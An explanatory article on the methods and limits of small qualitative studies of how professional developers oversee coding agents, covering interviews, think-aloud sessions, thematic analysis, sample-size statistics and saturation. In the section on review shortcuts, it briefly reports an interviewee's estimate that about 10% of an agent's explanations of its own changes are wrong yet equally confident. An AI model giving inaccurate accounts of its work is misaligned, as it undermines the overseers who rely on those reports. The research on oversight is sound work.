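# Methodological limits of qualitative studies of coding agent users

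## What are these studies, and why do people rely on them?

Qualitative studies of coding agent users examine how software developers work with AI tools that write code. Researchers interpret interviews, observations or open-ended answers rather than measuring a population, and they typically study a dozen or two participants. The studies focus mainly on oversight, meaning what a person does to direct, check and correct an agent before, during and after its work.

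A coding agent is an AI tool that reads, edits and runs code in a project by itself over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, contrasts this with a chat assistant that only replies with text, which the user must then apply by hand. The difference matters for oversight because someone who copies code out of a chat window handles every line at least once, whereas an agent may change a dozen files and run several commands while the user isn't watching.

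### A short session with a coding agent

Suppose a developer maintains an online shop, and one of its tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should, fails. She types a prompt, an instruction in ordinary English, to a coding agent: "The checkout test fails when a customer enters two discount codes. Please fix it." *How Claude Code works*, a page of Anthropic's product documentation, describes six steps for a request like this. The agent runs the tests to see what fails, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. The result of each step determines the next, and the agent may take dozens of actions on a larger job.

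The developer can intervene at several points. She can ask for a plan first, and the agent will explore the project and write a proposal but leave the source files unchanged until she approves it. While the agent works, she can stop it with a keystroke or type a correction. If it needs to do something it doesn't already have permission to do, such as installing a new software library, it stops and shows a permission prompt, a request for approval of that one action. When it has finished, she can read the diff, which shows the old and new versions of the changed lines, and then try two discount codes in the shop herself. If she dislikes the result, Claude Code can restore the earlier files. It cannot reverse what a command has already done to a remote system such as a live database, which is one reason approval beforehand matters.

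How often the agent stops to ask depends on the product and its settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists a Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before most edits and commands, and an "accept edits" mode for people who would rather let edits through and review the diff afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual preset for Codex, OpenAI's rival agent, lets it edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but requires approval for edits elsewhere or for network access. Both products also offer forms of auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking about each action.

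Default settings also change. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files unless the user chose otherwise, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. In August 2026 the company changed this default for most of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a second AI model now reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, in place of a prompt to the user. A developer who told an interviewer in 2025 that she "approved everything the agent did" may have meant that she read forty commands in an afternoon or that she glanced at one diff. A researcher can learn little from her statement without knowing which tool she used and how she had set it up.

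Vibe coding, the least supervised way to use a coding agent, means building software by prompting the agent and accepting its code without reading it carefully. Much of the research is about where professional developers place themselves between vibe coding and checking every line, and what leads them to check more or less closely.

### Interviews, think-aloud sessions and open-ended surveys

The most common method is the semi-structured interview. The researcher prepares a guide with topics and open questions, but can change the order, drop questions and follow up on unexpected remarks. *Practical guidance to qualitative research. Part 3* gives 30 to 90 minutes as the normal length. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked developers what they do before an agent starts, while it runs and after it stops. One question was "How do you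 test the correctness of the agents' actions and outputs?" The great advantage of an interview over a written questionnaire is that the researcher can follow up on the answer. If a developer replies that he relies on the tests, for example, the interviewer can ask who wrote them.

Interviews produce self-report, a participant's own account of what they do. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020), a guide for health researchers, recommends interviews for learning about experiences, opinions and motivations, and observation for actual behaviour.

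In a think-aloud session, researchers observe a participant who says what they are thinking while they work. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched each developer for 45 minutes over a video call, then interviewed them for 30 minutes. The developers chose their own tasks and used their usual tools, and the researchers asked questions while they worked. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) used a similar format, in which experienced developers each brought their own coding task to a 40-minute session. The recording shows whether the participant opened the diff, how long they spent on it and what they typed next. The commentary adds what the participant was looking for, which the screen doesn't show. However, it also requires the participant to explain their work to a stranger while doing it.

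In an open-ended survey, people type answers in their own words. Huang and colleagues ran one alongside their observations. It took about 15 minutes and combined free-text questions with a few rating scales. Respondents were asked to recall the last time they had used agents to develop software and to describe, among other things, which parts of that job the agents had handled well and which badly. Asking about one occasion discourages people from describing their ideal routine. A survey like this reaches far more people than a researcher could observe in person, but nobody can ask a respondent what "I reviewed it" meant. Busetto and colleagues also object that written surveys can only measure what the researcher already expects to matter. That objection is fair for tick-boxes but less so for free text, where respondents can raise something the researchers had never considered, even if the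 researchers cannot then ask them more about it.

### How a transcript becomes a finding

An hour of conversation produces many pages of transcript, so researchers need a systematic way to draw conclusions about developers from them. Most use a version of thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke (2022), in *Thematic Analysis*, define as a set of methods for identifying and interpreting patterns of meaning across qualitative data. The researchers attach short descriptive labels, called "codes" (unrelated to program code), to passages of text or recordings, then group the codes into themes.

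In an invented example, a developer says in an interview, "At first I read every command. Now, if it's only running the tests, I just press yes. I slow down when it wants to delete something." A researcher might attach the codes "checks less with experience", "approves routine commands unread" and "slows down for deletions". Another participant says she skims most diffs but reads every line that touches payments, which the researcher codes as "reads payment code closely". The codes about deletions and payments seem related, so the researcher groups them under the theme "developers check most carefully where a mistake would do the most harm".

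Neither participant stated this theme, which is the researcher's interpretation of what both were doing. It is more useful than either quotation because it might also cover a third developer who works on medical devices and never mentions deletions or payments. But it is open to challenge, because a different analyst could have focused on "now I just press yes" and built a theme about habit.

Real projects do the same with more material and more rounds. Dhanorkar and colleagues began with codes in the participants' own words, such as "set deny lists" (a deny list names actions that the agent must never take). They grouped these into 13 broader codes, then grouped those into the two categories they used to organise their findings. Huang and colleagues coded the observations and the survey answers separately, then clustered similar codes from both. The published paper normally presents each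 theme with a few quotations, so that readers can judge whether the theme's label fits the quotations.

The stages also overlap. Busetto and colleagues describe qualitative work as a cycle in which early analysis can change the later interview questions, the choice of participants and even the research question. If three developers in a row bring up deletions, the interviewer will probably ask the fourth about them. This is sensible when the purpose is to understand a practice nobody has described before, but it makes it awkward to count how many developers mention deletions, because only the fourth was asked about them.

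### Which practices exist, and how common they are

A study of developers can have either of two aims, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion. One aim is to find out what practices exist and why people adopt them, for example whether some developers approve commands without reading them, and what reasons they give. The other is to estimate how common a practice is, for example what share of developers approve commands without reading them, and what share of commands they approve this way.

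Researchers use interviews and think-aloud sessions to learn what kinds of things happen and why. Busetto and colleagues adopt a definition of qualitative research as the study of the nature of phenomena, including their different manifestations and contexts but excluding their range and frequency. They illustrate its strength with an Australian study of why patients from Aboriginal communities came late, or not at all, to specialist hospital services. Interviews with patients and staff revealed that transport was among the biggest obstacles and that some towns had no bus to the hospital. A statistician could have counted the late arrivals, but could have tested only explanations that someone had already thought of.

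Telemetry and interviews also provide different information about permission prompts. Anthropic reports from telemetry, the records of behaviour that a tool logs automatically, that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Interviews could not produce that number. But the percentage doesn't show whether developers read each command and correctly judge it harmless or approve it from habit. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people approve reflexively, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Distinguishing careful approval from habit requires other evidence, and asking or watching developers is an obvious way to start gathering it.

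To estimate how common a habit is, researchers have to define a population, draw a sample that resembles it, ask everyone the same question and count the answers. Qualitative researchers deliberately depart from this. *The Work Behind Delegation* recruited participants across different roles and backgrounds to capture variation in how people supervise agents. This helps researchers find unusual practices, since a habit that one developer in fifty has is as informative as one that half of them share. But because the sample was chosen for variety, the share of participants with a habit doesn't show how common it is among developers generally.

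Open questions can also lead to undercounting. Huang and colleagues note that 50 of their 99 survey respondents mentioned driving the software's architecture and design themselves, without being asked about a preference for control. Some of the other 49 may do the same but have written about something else, so 50 is closer to a minimum for that group than an estimate. Qualitative researchers disagree about whether to print such counts. Readers can use a count to see whether a theme rests on one talkative participant or on ten, which seems reason enough to print it, as long as nobody uses it to estimate how common the theme is across the profession.

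Surveys that ask everyone the same questions can come closer to measuring how common an experience is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that most reported a lighter workload, while many still found supervision mentally demanding. The respondents came from a community channel and Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Whether the findings hold for developers in general depends on how closely these respondents resemble other developers.

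Testing cause and effect also falls outside the definition. An interview can show that a developer says she stopped reading commands because there were too many, but it would take an experiment to find out whether she would start again if there were fewer.

Small samples are much less of a problem for claims about what kinds of behavior exist than for claims about how common they are. One well-documented case of a developer approving commands without reading them is enough to show that the practice exists, and her explanation may suggest what to look for in other developers. Dhanorkar and colleagues claim no more than this when they call their work exploratory and say that their findings are not fully generalizable.

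### Why the studies matter beyond software

Programmers are among the first professionals to supervise AI agents as part of their daily work. The European Union's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such frameworks assume oversight is feasible without examining what it looks like in practice. The research they reviewed did little to fill this gap, since much of it was conceptual and much of the rest consisted of controlled studies in which people checked AI output on artificial tasks. Accounts of developers at work are valuable partly because there is so little other evidence of how people supervise AI on the job.

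Dhanorkar and colleagues also explain why they began with heavy users in well-resourced companies. They argue that software engineers are the professionals most likely to understand the technology's limits, so the difficulties engineers meet are likely to be worse for everyone else. Interviews about code review are therefore relevant to the debate about scaling oversight, which concerns whether people can still catch and correct errors as agents do more work, for longer, in greater numbers. Developers already supervise these tools daily and know them better than most of the people who will later depend on them, so changes in how developers check the work as agents take on more of it are an early sign of whether human oversight will last elsewhere.

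## What did the main studies do and find?

Three qualitative studies examine how experienced developers oversee coding agents. In the earliest, from December 2025, Huang and colleagues asked whether professionals supervise their agents or simply trust them. In a June 2026 paper, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked what the supervision consists of. *The Work Behind Delegation*, from September 2026, examines how the parts of supervision connect as a task proceeds.

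### Controlling agents instead of vibe coding

When Huang and colleagues began their study, some people online were claiming to run a dozen agents at once, and studies of vibe coding were starting to appear. The researchers suspected that experienced professionals worked differently. They defined "experienced" as having at least three years of professional work, and observed 13 such developers, almost all recruited through their own contacts. The median participant had nine years of experience. During the sessions, five worked on production software, three on research prototypes, and five on side projects or open-source software. The researchers also ran a survey, emailing 4,141 people who had been active in AI-related projects on GitHub. They received 249 responses and analysed 99.

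Their main conclusion is that professional developers "control the agents through planning and supervision" rather than vibe code. Eleven of the 13 people they observed were building something new, and all eleven directed the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it. The remaining two were only fixing bugs.

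The researchers also measured how much work participants gave the agent at a time by counting the separate instructions in each prompt, such as the items on a to-do list, and the steps that the agent then carried out. The median was 1.8 steps per prompt, with individual participants ranging from 1.0 to 5.0. Two participants had plans with 70 steps or more, but neither let the agent do more than six at once. Each instruction counted as a step regardless of how much code it required, so adding one field to a form and building a whole login page could each count as one.

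Participants reviewed different things depending on how well they knew the subject. Nine of them, working in their own area of expertise, read every change the agent made. (The paper describes one of the nine as an expert in one place and an outsider in another.) To get something changed, five of the nine told the agent to do it and four edited the code themselves. Three other participants were working in unfamiliar areas and didn't read the changes. They kept track of the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. Two of them refused software packages that the agent tried to install, and one used a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program, to find out why the agent's code misbehaved. These three still kept control as the researchers use the word, which therefore covers more than reading code. The last of the 13 participants wrote the code himself and used the agent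 to explain how the existing software fitted together.

Survey respondents said they modified the agent's code about half the time, on average. They largely agreed about which tasks suit an agent. For small or simple tasks, 33 respondents described agents as suitable and one as unsuitable. The split was 28 to 2 for following a well-defined plan, 3 to 16 for complex tasks, and 2 to 15 for work that requires knowledge of the particular business, such as how a shop's discounts combine. Nobody said that agents could replace human judgment, and 12 said they couldn't. Opinion was more divided about high-level planning and design, with 13 in favour of using agents and 23 against. Respondents still rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with programming without them, at 5.1 out of 6.

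Huang and colleagues attribute professionals' reluctance to vibe code mainly to the kind of work they do. Professionals build products that other people depend on, often in codebases they already know and with requirements set in advance, which leaves little room to let the agent choose the direction. The researchers expect their core findings to hold even as the tools improve.

### Four forms of oversight

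Dhanorkar and colleagues describe in more detail what control involves. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 developers over video for about an hour each. They recruited professional contacts first, then asked them to suggest others. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. The researchers distinguish four forms of oversight by timing and purpose.

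A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task. A developer can adjust the agent's settings, forbid it to delete certain things, or keep a file of standing instructions in the project for the agent to read each time. One interviewee considered this file his most important asset and constantly improved it. Another had barely touched the settings and used the default mode. Several felt they had little control over what the agent then did, and one was using an agent a different team had set up.

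In co-planning, the developer and the agent work out an approach to a task together. The developer might ask for a plan and object to parts of it, or write the crucial few lines herself and leave the rest to the agent. Developers also split large tasks into chunks that they can test separately. One interviewee had learned not to leave an agent alone on a project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one, which produced a "hodgepodge". The hard part is knowing how much detail to give. Agents miss requirements that seem obvious to a person, but at some point spelling everything out takes more effort than the agent saves.

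The interviewees seldom monitored the agent in real time, meaning that they seldom watched it work and stepped in if necessary. In *Sharp Tools* (2025), by Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, participants usually did follow the agent live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that small tasks explain the difference. In production work, their interviewees usually gave an agent something it could finish in a few dozen seconds to a minute, so they could glance at it or just wait for the result. They noticed trouble indirectly, for example when a run took unusually long. Correcting the agent halfway was also unreliable, and one developer found that he had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

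Interviewees talked most about post hoc review, which means checking the work once the agent has finished. How strictly they reviewed depended on the stakes. One developer who worked on production software read and approved every line, because his colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes she needed only for a demonstration. Review is laborious partly because people read their own code faster than somebody else's. Reviewers also have to start again after every correction, because an agent that fixes one problem may change other code at the same time.

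Earlier research had mostly treated oversight as watching an agent or checking its output. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that it also includes preventing errors through settings and plans. This matters for scaling oversight because a rule that forbids deletions takes the same effort to write however often the agent runs, while the time needed to read code grows with the amount of code.

### Shortcuts for reviewing code

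Interviewees often found it impractical to review everything an agent produced. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four heuristics that developers used instead.

Some developers assumed that the code was good if the agent's plan looked good. One said that he looked at the plan and objected to anything he didn't like, but didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading, and it works as long as the agent follows the plan.

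Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One always had the agent run the tests and show him the results, which were easier to check than the code. Another imagined that nobody would need to look at the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product was supposed to do. That would be hard to guarantee. In the online shop from the earlier example, a test that enters two different discount codes would still pass if the agent's fix also let customers use the same code twice. Several interviewees acknowledged that checking code this way is only as reliable as the tests.

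Some developers also saved time by skimming. One skimmed the name and inputs of each function and, if a function looked out of place, asked the agent whether it was needed. He also compared the agent's explanation of what it was doing with the changes it made. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check whether the main parts were there and connected. Both relied partly on the agent's own account of its work. A different interviewee estimated that 10% of the agent's explanations were wrong and said that it sounded just as confident in those cases.

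The last shortcut was to trust the agent on unfamiliar work, where developers had little basis for judging the code. One said she usually had to trust the model when it used a software library she didn't know. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but said he was no judge of Go. He could truthfully have told a survey that he read the code. A third developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and was more confident when they agreed, which helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

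Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these shortcuts to bounded rationality rather than laziness. Bounded rationality is the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and information settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The researchers think anyone who oversees a fast and complicated agent will have to do the same. They leave open which shortcuts are too risky.

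### Supervision as a cycle

Researchers at KAIST in South Korea wanted to know how one supervisory activity leads to another. They started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's model of how people supervise machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan divided this work into five stages: planning, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Coding agents have more freedom than these machines to decide how to do a task, so it was unclear whether the same stages would fit.

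*The Work Behind Delegation* analysed sessions with 19 developers recruited through university forums and developer communities in South Korea and through LinkedIn and other networks abroad. After the think-aloud part, participants spent about 30 minutes drawing a diagram of how they supervise an agent, deciding which stages to distinguish and marking the loops between them. Before they drew, the researchers showed them Sheridan's model but told them they didn't have to follow it. After eight sessions, the researchers drafted a common framework. They then checked it against each of the remaining 11 sessions and, as a result, removed one stage and added one loop.

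The finished framework has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. For example, the developer with the failing checkout test begins in Plan by describing the problem, what a correct fix would do and which files the agent must leave alone. She may revise this description several times, perhaps with the agent's suggestions. While the agent works, she can Monitor its reasoning and commands, or Wait and do something else. Participants who waited planned the next task, supervised another agent or watched YouTube, and some alternated between monitoring and waiting. If she sees that the agent has fundamentally misunderstood the problem, she stops it and returns to Plan.

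When the agent finishes, she moves to Review, where she may run the tests, read the diff and try out the discount codes herself. If something is wrong, she can choose Teach and tell the agent what to correct, and the work then returns to Review through Monitor or Wait. She can also choose Manual Fix, correct the code herself and review it again. Participants did this when a change was so small that explaining it would have taken longer than making it. Once satisfied, she can start the next task or first go to Update Assets, where she adds a lesson to the files that guide the agent in future, for instance that discounts must never bring a price below zero.

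The differences from Sheridan's model come from what the agents can do. In his model, supervisors decided on a plan and then translated it into commands for the machine. A coding agent can act on a plan in ordinary language, so writing the plan also teaches the agent what to do, and the Teach stage covers only corrections. Sheridan included the assessment of results in monitoring, but the developers treated it as a separate stage. He described learning as improving the supervisor's understanding, whereas the developers wrote their lessons down for the agent.

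The researchers then used the framework to analyse 102 discussion threads from May to August 2026 in three Reddit forums for developers. In the 30 threads they read first, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision, including 366 for Review, 73 for Monitor and 40 for Manual Fix. What people discuss online may not match how they spend their time, however. The developers in the threads struggled to keep agents to what they had asked for, to get code that was well written as well as functional, and to keep understanding software they hadn't written themselves.

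They responded by moving much of the work out of Monitor and Review. Some said they planned so thoroughly that agents could run for days without interruption. Others had models from different companies check each other's code, expecting each to miss different things. One kept a file in which the agent recorded every mistake it made. Some relied on hooks, small programs that run automatically at a set point, such as after every edit. One developer explained that a hook runs every time, whereas an agent may give a written instruction less weight as a session goes on.

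### Three related studies

Kumar and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 real problems in projects they had contributed to. Most had never used a coding agent before. They dropped four problems for unrelated reasons and were satisfied with the result for 16 of the other 29. Some participants gave the agent the whole problem at once, while others asked for one part at a time. The second group wrote more prompts per problem (11.0, compared with 7.0) and had more success.

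*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) combined an experiment with written comments from participants. The 20 participants were students who regularly used GitHub Copilot but had never used an agent. Each worked on problems with Copilot, which in this study suggested code and answered questions, and with an agent called OpenHands. They got 60% of the tasks right with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Their correct solutions took 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. However, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, a preference that was not statistically significant.

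*Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025) studied people who vibe code, using interviews and posts on Reddit and LinkedIn. In its theory, a person's trust in the AI determines how far they move from working alongside it to handing the job over. Even these people often complained about reviewing and debugging the code.

The table lists all six studies in order of publication.

| Study | Method | Sample | Recruitment | Tools | Fieldwork | Published |
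|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Think-aloud observation, about 60 minutes; questionnaires | 19 developers | Invitations to Microsoft staff who contributed to selected open-source projects | Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Early 2025 | June 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues | Experiment in which everyone used both tools; survey | 20 students | University mailing lists | OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 3.7; GitHub Copilot | April–May 2025 | July 2025 |
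| Pimenova and colleagues | Interviews; analysis of online posts | 11 interviewees; 134 threads and posts | Referrals and a post on a Reddit forum for vibe coding | No single tool | May–July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Huang and colleagues | Think-aloud observation with interview; survey | 13 observed; 99 surveyed | Contacts and one referral; emails to GitHub users | Mostly Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot | August–October 2025 | December 2025 |
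| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Interviews, about 60 minutes | 17 developers | Contacts and referrals | Mostly GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code | July–August 2025 | June 2026 |
| *The Work Behind Delegation* | Interview, think-aloud observation and diagram; analysis of Reddit threads | 19 developers; 102 threads | University forums, developer communities and LinkedIn | Mostly Claude Code and Codex | Sessions undated; threads from May–August 2026 | September 2026 |

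### What the studies agree on

Developers do much of their supervision before the agent starts. All three main studies found that they put effort into plans and instructions so they would have less to repair afterwards. The newcomers Kumar and colleagues observed did this less. They contributed their own knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts that asked for new code and 65% of those that asked for revisions. The three participants who had used Cursor before offered such knowledge more often in both cases, so developers may learn to plan ahead from experience with agents.

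Developers also tend to hand over work in small pieces. Huang and colleagues counted 1.8 steps per prompt, which fits the one-minute tasks that Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about the same summer. A year later, one developer in the Reddit threads was breaking features into smaller pieces than they would have when programming by hand. The agents that reportedly ran for days are an exception, but their users attributed the long runs to unusually detailed plans.

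Most developers check the agent's work, but few check all of it equally closely. Kumar and colleagues found that participants reviewed the diff after 67% of the responses in which the agent changed code. Developers read more closely when other people will depend on the software, and less closely when it is a prototype. They also seem to read less when they don't know the field, which is worrying because an agent's mistakes are probably hardest to notice then. Huang and colleagues observed three participants who didn't read the diffs, and all three were doing unfamiliar work. Dhanorkar and colleagues heard from developers who trusted the agent because they couldn't judge its code.

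Finally, agents make code easier to write but harder to understand. The students in the experiment by Chen and colleagues asked why the agent had deleted functions or created so many files. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent quite a while working out how the code functioned just to change a font size, because she hadn't written it. The much larger survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* is consistent with this. Its respondents want agents to be reliable before they give them more autonomy, but they also want to be able to limit what an agent does, see what it is doing and undo it afterwards.

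## What can a dozen or two participants show?

The three main studies observed or interviewed 13, 17 and 19 developers. Probability theory can roughly estimate how much groups of this size reveal about a whole profession, but it assumes random sampling, in which every developer has the same chance of selection. None of these studies sampled at random, so the calculations below cover only the uncertainty due to group size, not any bias in who took part.

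### The chance of missing a practice

If a share p of all developers have a certain habit, such as letting an agent change a live database without approval, the chance that n randomly chosen participants all lack it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one has it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A study of 13 people therefore has about a 75% chance of including someone with the habit if one developer in ten has it, and about a 49% chance if one in twenty does.

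| Share of developers with the habit | Chance with 13 participants | With 17 | With 19 | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98% | 99% | over 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 75% | 83% | 86% | 29 |
| 5% | 49% | 58% | 62% | 59 |
| 1% | 12% | 16% | 17% | 299 |

These figures also hold only if everyone who has the habit shows it while being observed. If they show it in only half of 45-minute sessions, a habit that 10% of developers have is as hard to observe as one that 5% have and always show.

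Small studies are therefore unlikely to miss common practices but will often miss rare ones. This weakness matters for oversight because a rare habit can do a lot of damage. If one developer in a hundred gives an agent unrestricted access to a live database, a study of 13 developers will miss the practice about seven times out of eight.

### What nine out of 13 says about the profession

Huang and colleagues saw nine of their 13 participants (69%) review every change the agent made. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 91%. If the true share were 39%, a random sample of 13 would include nine or more such developers only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is defined in the same way. So even with a random sample, reviewing every change could be a minority habit or nearly universal. One participant had no agent-written code to review, and excluding him changes the result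 to nine of 12, or 75%, with an interval from 43% to 95%.

Huang and colleagues report the 69% and say it aligns with an earlier study of 16 open-source developers by Joel Becker and colleagues, in which 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. The match is weak evidence, because groups this small would seem to agree across a wide range of results. Even if only five of the 16 had said they read every line, the difference between the two groups would not have been significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts.

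A precise estimate takes far more than a dozen or two participants. In *How many cases do I need?* (2009), the sociologist Mario Small gives the example of a student who wants to estimate the answer to one yes-or-no question to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. She needs 385 respondents for a population of two million, and still 278 for a population of only 1,000.

A behavior can also be fairly common even if nobody in a small sample shows it. If none of 13 randomly chosen developers does something, up to about 21% of the population still could, because a sample of 13 would miss a behavior that common about 5% of the time (0.79^13 ≈ 0.05). Huang and colleagues saw nobody vibe code in their sense of the word, since all 13 participants kept some control over how the agent built the software. That result is compatible with a fifth of professionals vibe coding.

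Huang and colleagues acknowledge that 13 is a small sample. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding experienced developers who could share their work, and say they compensated with the survey of 99. The survey makes unusual practices much easier to find, provided that respondents mention them, but it is less useful for establishing that something doesn't happen. Nobody in the survey said that agents could replace human judgment, and zero out of 99 would normally put the upper bound on the share of developers who think so at 3%. But only 12 respondents addressed the matter, and if only they count, the upper bound is 22%.

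### When further interviews add nothing new

Many qualitative researchers would say that these calculations miss the purpose of their work. They usually judge a sample by whether it reaches saturation, the point at which further interviews add no new codes or themes. If the last few developers interviewed describe no new forms of checking, the researchers have probably found the main ones, whatever share of the profession uses each.

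Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, measured how soon additional interviews stop producing new codes. They used 60 interviews, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria, with women at high risk of HIV about how people discuss sex and how honestly they report it to researchers. Two analysts coded the transcripts in batches of six and recorded how the list of codes grew. The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 codes, the next six added 20, and the remaining 18 added nine. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more, of which only one was new in substance. The first twelve interviews had produced 92% of the Ghanaian codes and 88% of the codes from both countries.

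Common ideas appeared first, as expected. Twelve interviews yielded 35 of the 36 most widespread codes among the 60 women, but only 82% of the least widespread ones. These figures somewhat overstate coverage because they leave out ideas that never came up in any interview. If 2% of a population hold a view, 30 random interviews are more likely than not to miss it, and the researchers won't know it is missing.

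Later research found similar numbers. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed tests of saturation in 16 sets of interviews. Leaving out a few extreme cases, saturation came after nine to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. However, fully understanding an idea takes more interviews than hearing it for the first time. In one of the studies, nine interviews produced 91% of the codes, but the researchers needed between 16 and 24 to stop learning new things about what the codes meant. Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, similarly suggest nine interviews to find themes and 24 to understand their meaning. For example, a researcher might know after nine interviews that developers rely on tests instead of reading code, but could need another 15 to learn when they stop trusting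 the tests.

By this standard, 13 to 19 developers are enough to identify the main themes but perhaps too few to understand them in depth. However, the benchmarks come mostly from health research with similar participants and narrow aims, and Hennink and Kaiser warn against applying them confidently to other kinds of study. Guest and colleagues say their result also depended on asking everyone the same questions, since new questions keep producing new answers. Developers who bring different tools and tasks to a session vary more than most of the groups behind the benchmarks. A study comparing groups, such as developers on familiar and unfamiliar projects, might need 12 people in each, according to Guest and colleagues, but Huang and colleagues had only a handful on unfamiliar projects.

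Saturation is also easier to claim than to demonstrate. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of 220 focus-group studies, in which 83% used saturation to justify their sample size but explained only superficially how they had reached it. Braun and Clarke object to the idea itself, arguing that deciding when to stop collecting data is a subjective judgment that depends on the study and that researchers can't fully settle in advance. A researcher who brings a new question to the same transcripts will probably find something new, so saturation depends partly on when the analyst stops looking.

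*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) proposes a different standard, information power. The more relevant information each participant provides, the fewer participants a study needs. A small group is more likely to suffice if the aim is narrow, the participants have exactly the relevant experience, an established theory guides the work, the conversations are rich, and the analysis goes deep into a few cases instead of comparing many. *The Work Behind Delegation* does well on most of these criteria. It examined how the parts of supervision fit together, started from Sheridan's theory and drew on 90 minutes with each experienced user. Huang and colleagues asked four broad questions, about values, strategies, suitable tasks and feelings, so each participant had more topics to cover. Information power helps explain why 19 people might be plenty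 for one study and too few for another, but it doesn't provide a number at which to stop recruiting.

Hennink and Kaiser also reject formulas like the one at the start of this section as a way to choose a sample size. Such formulas usually assume a random sample and require researchers to know beforehand how common a theme is, which isn't the main concern of qualitative research. That is a good reason not to plan interviews with a formula, but the width of the interval is still relevant once a study reports a percentage, because "69% of observed developers" prompts readers to think about how common the practice is.

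### Cases instead of samples

Small goes further and argues that statistical representativeness is the wrong goal for small interview studies. He imagines a student who picks 100 people at random from a telephone directory and persuades 35 to give long interviews. Random selection gains her little, because 35 is too few for a precise estimate, and people who talk to a stranger for two hours may differ from those who hang up. Developers who agree to share their screens with researchers may be unusual too, even if they were invited at random. Studying each person in more depth doesn't make the findings more representative either. In another of Small's examples, a researcher interviews one statistically average American about Turkey joining the European Union, and another 200 hours with her would reveal nothing more about what Americans in general think.

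He adapts the methodologist Robert Yin's distinction between two ways of designing a study. Under sampling logic, researchers fix the number of participants in advance, give everyone a known chance of selection, ask them all the same questions and estimate how common something is. Under case logic, they treat each interview as a separate case, much like an experiment. They use the first case to form an explanation, choose the next to test it, and revise their questions as they go. They stop when new cases no longer surprise them. This approach can explain how something works, but it doesn't estimate how often it happens.

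For example, a researcher might interview a developer who skims the agent's changes because his project has thorough tests. She could then interview another developer with thorough tests, expecting him to skim too, and one with hardly any tests, expecting him to read closely. If the third developer also skims, she would need to revise her explanation. Perhaps he is building a prototype that nobody will use, in which case she could next look for developers whose prototypes do have users. After a dozen such interviews, she could have a well-tested account of when developers skim, but she still wouldn't know what share of them do.

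Choosing people deliberately also partly solves the problem of rare practices. If 5% of developers have a habit, a researcher would need about 200 random participants to find ten who have it. She could instead advertise for people with that habit, but only if she already suspects that it exists.

Small also distinguishes between good and bad hypotheses from small studies. A bad one has the form "All entities of type A will exhibit characteristic Z", which projects what the researcher saw onto everyone else. "Professional developers read every change" would be an example. In a better one, whether Y follows when X happens depends on W, and the researcher gives a reason why it should. An example is "Whether a professional reads the agent's changes depends on how well she knows the subject."

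The observations by Huang and colleagues offer some support for the second statement. Of the 12 participants with agent-written code to review, three did not necessarily read it, and all three were working outside their expertise. If familiarity made no difference, the chance that the three non-readers would be exactly the three people on unfamiliar work is one in 220. (It is one in 55 if the participant whom the paper calls both an expert and an outsider counts as a fourth outsider.) This calculation doesn't require a random sample, because it only compares the 12 participants with each other. However, researchers who look through a dozen cases can find some striking pattern by luck, and nobody assigned the tasks, so something else about the three projects may explain the difference. For instance, none of the three was working on production software, although four other participants outside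 production work did read everything.

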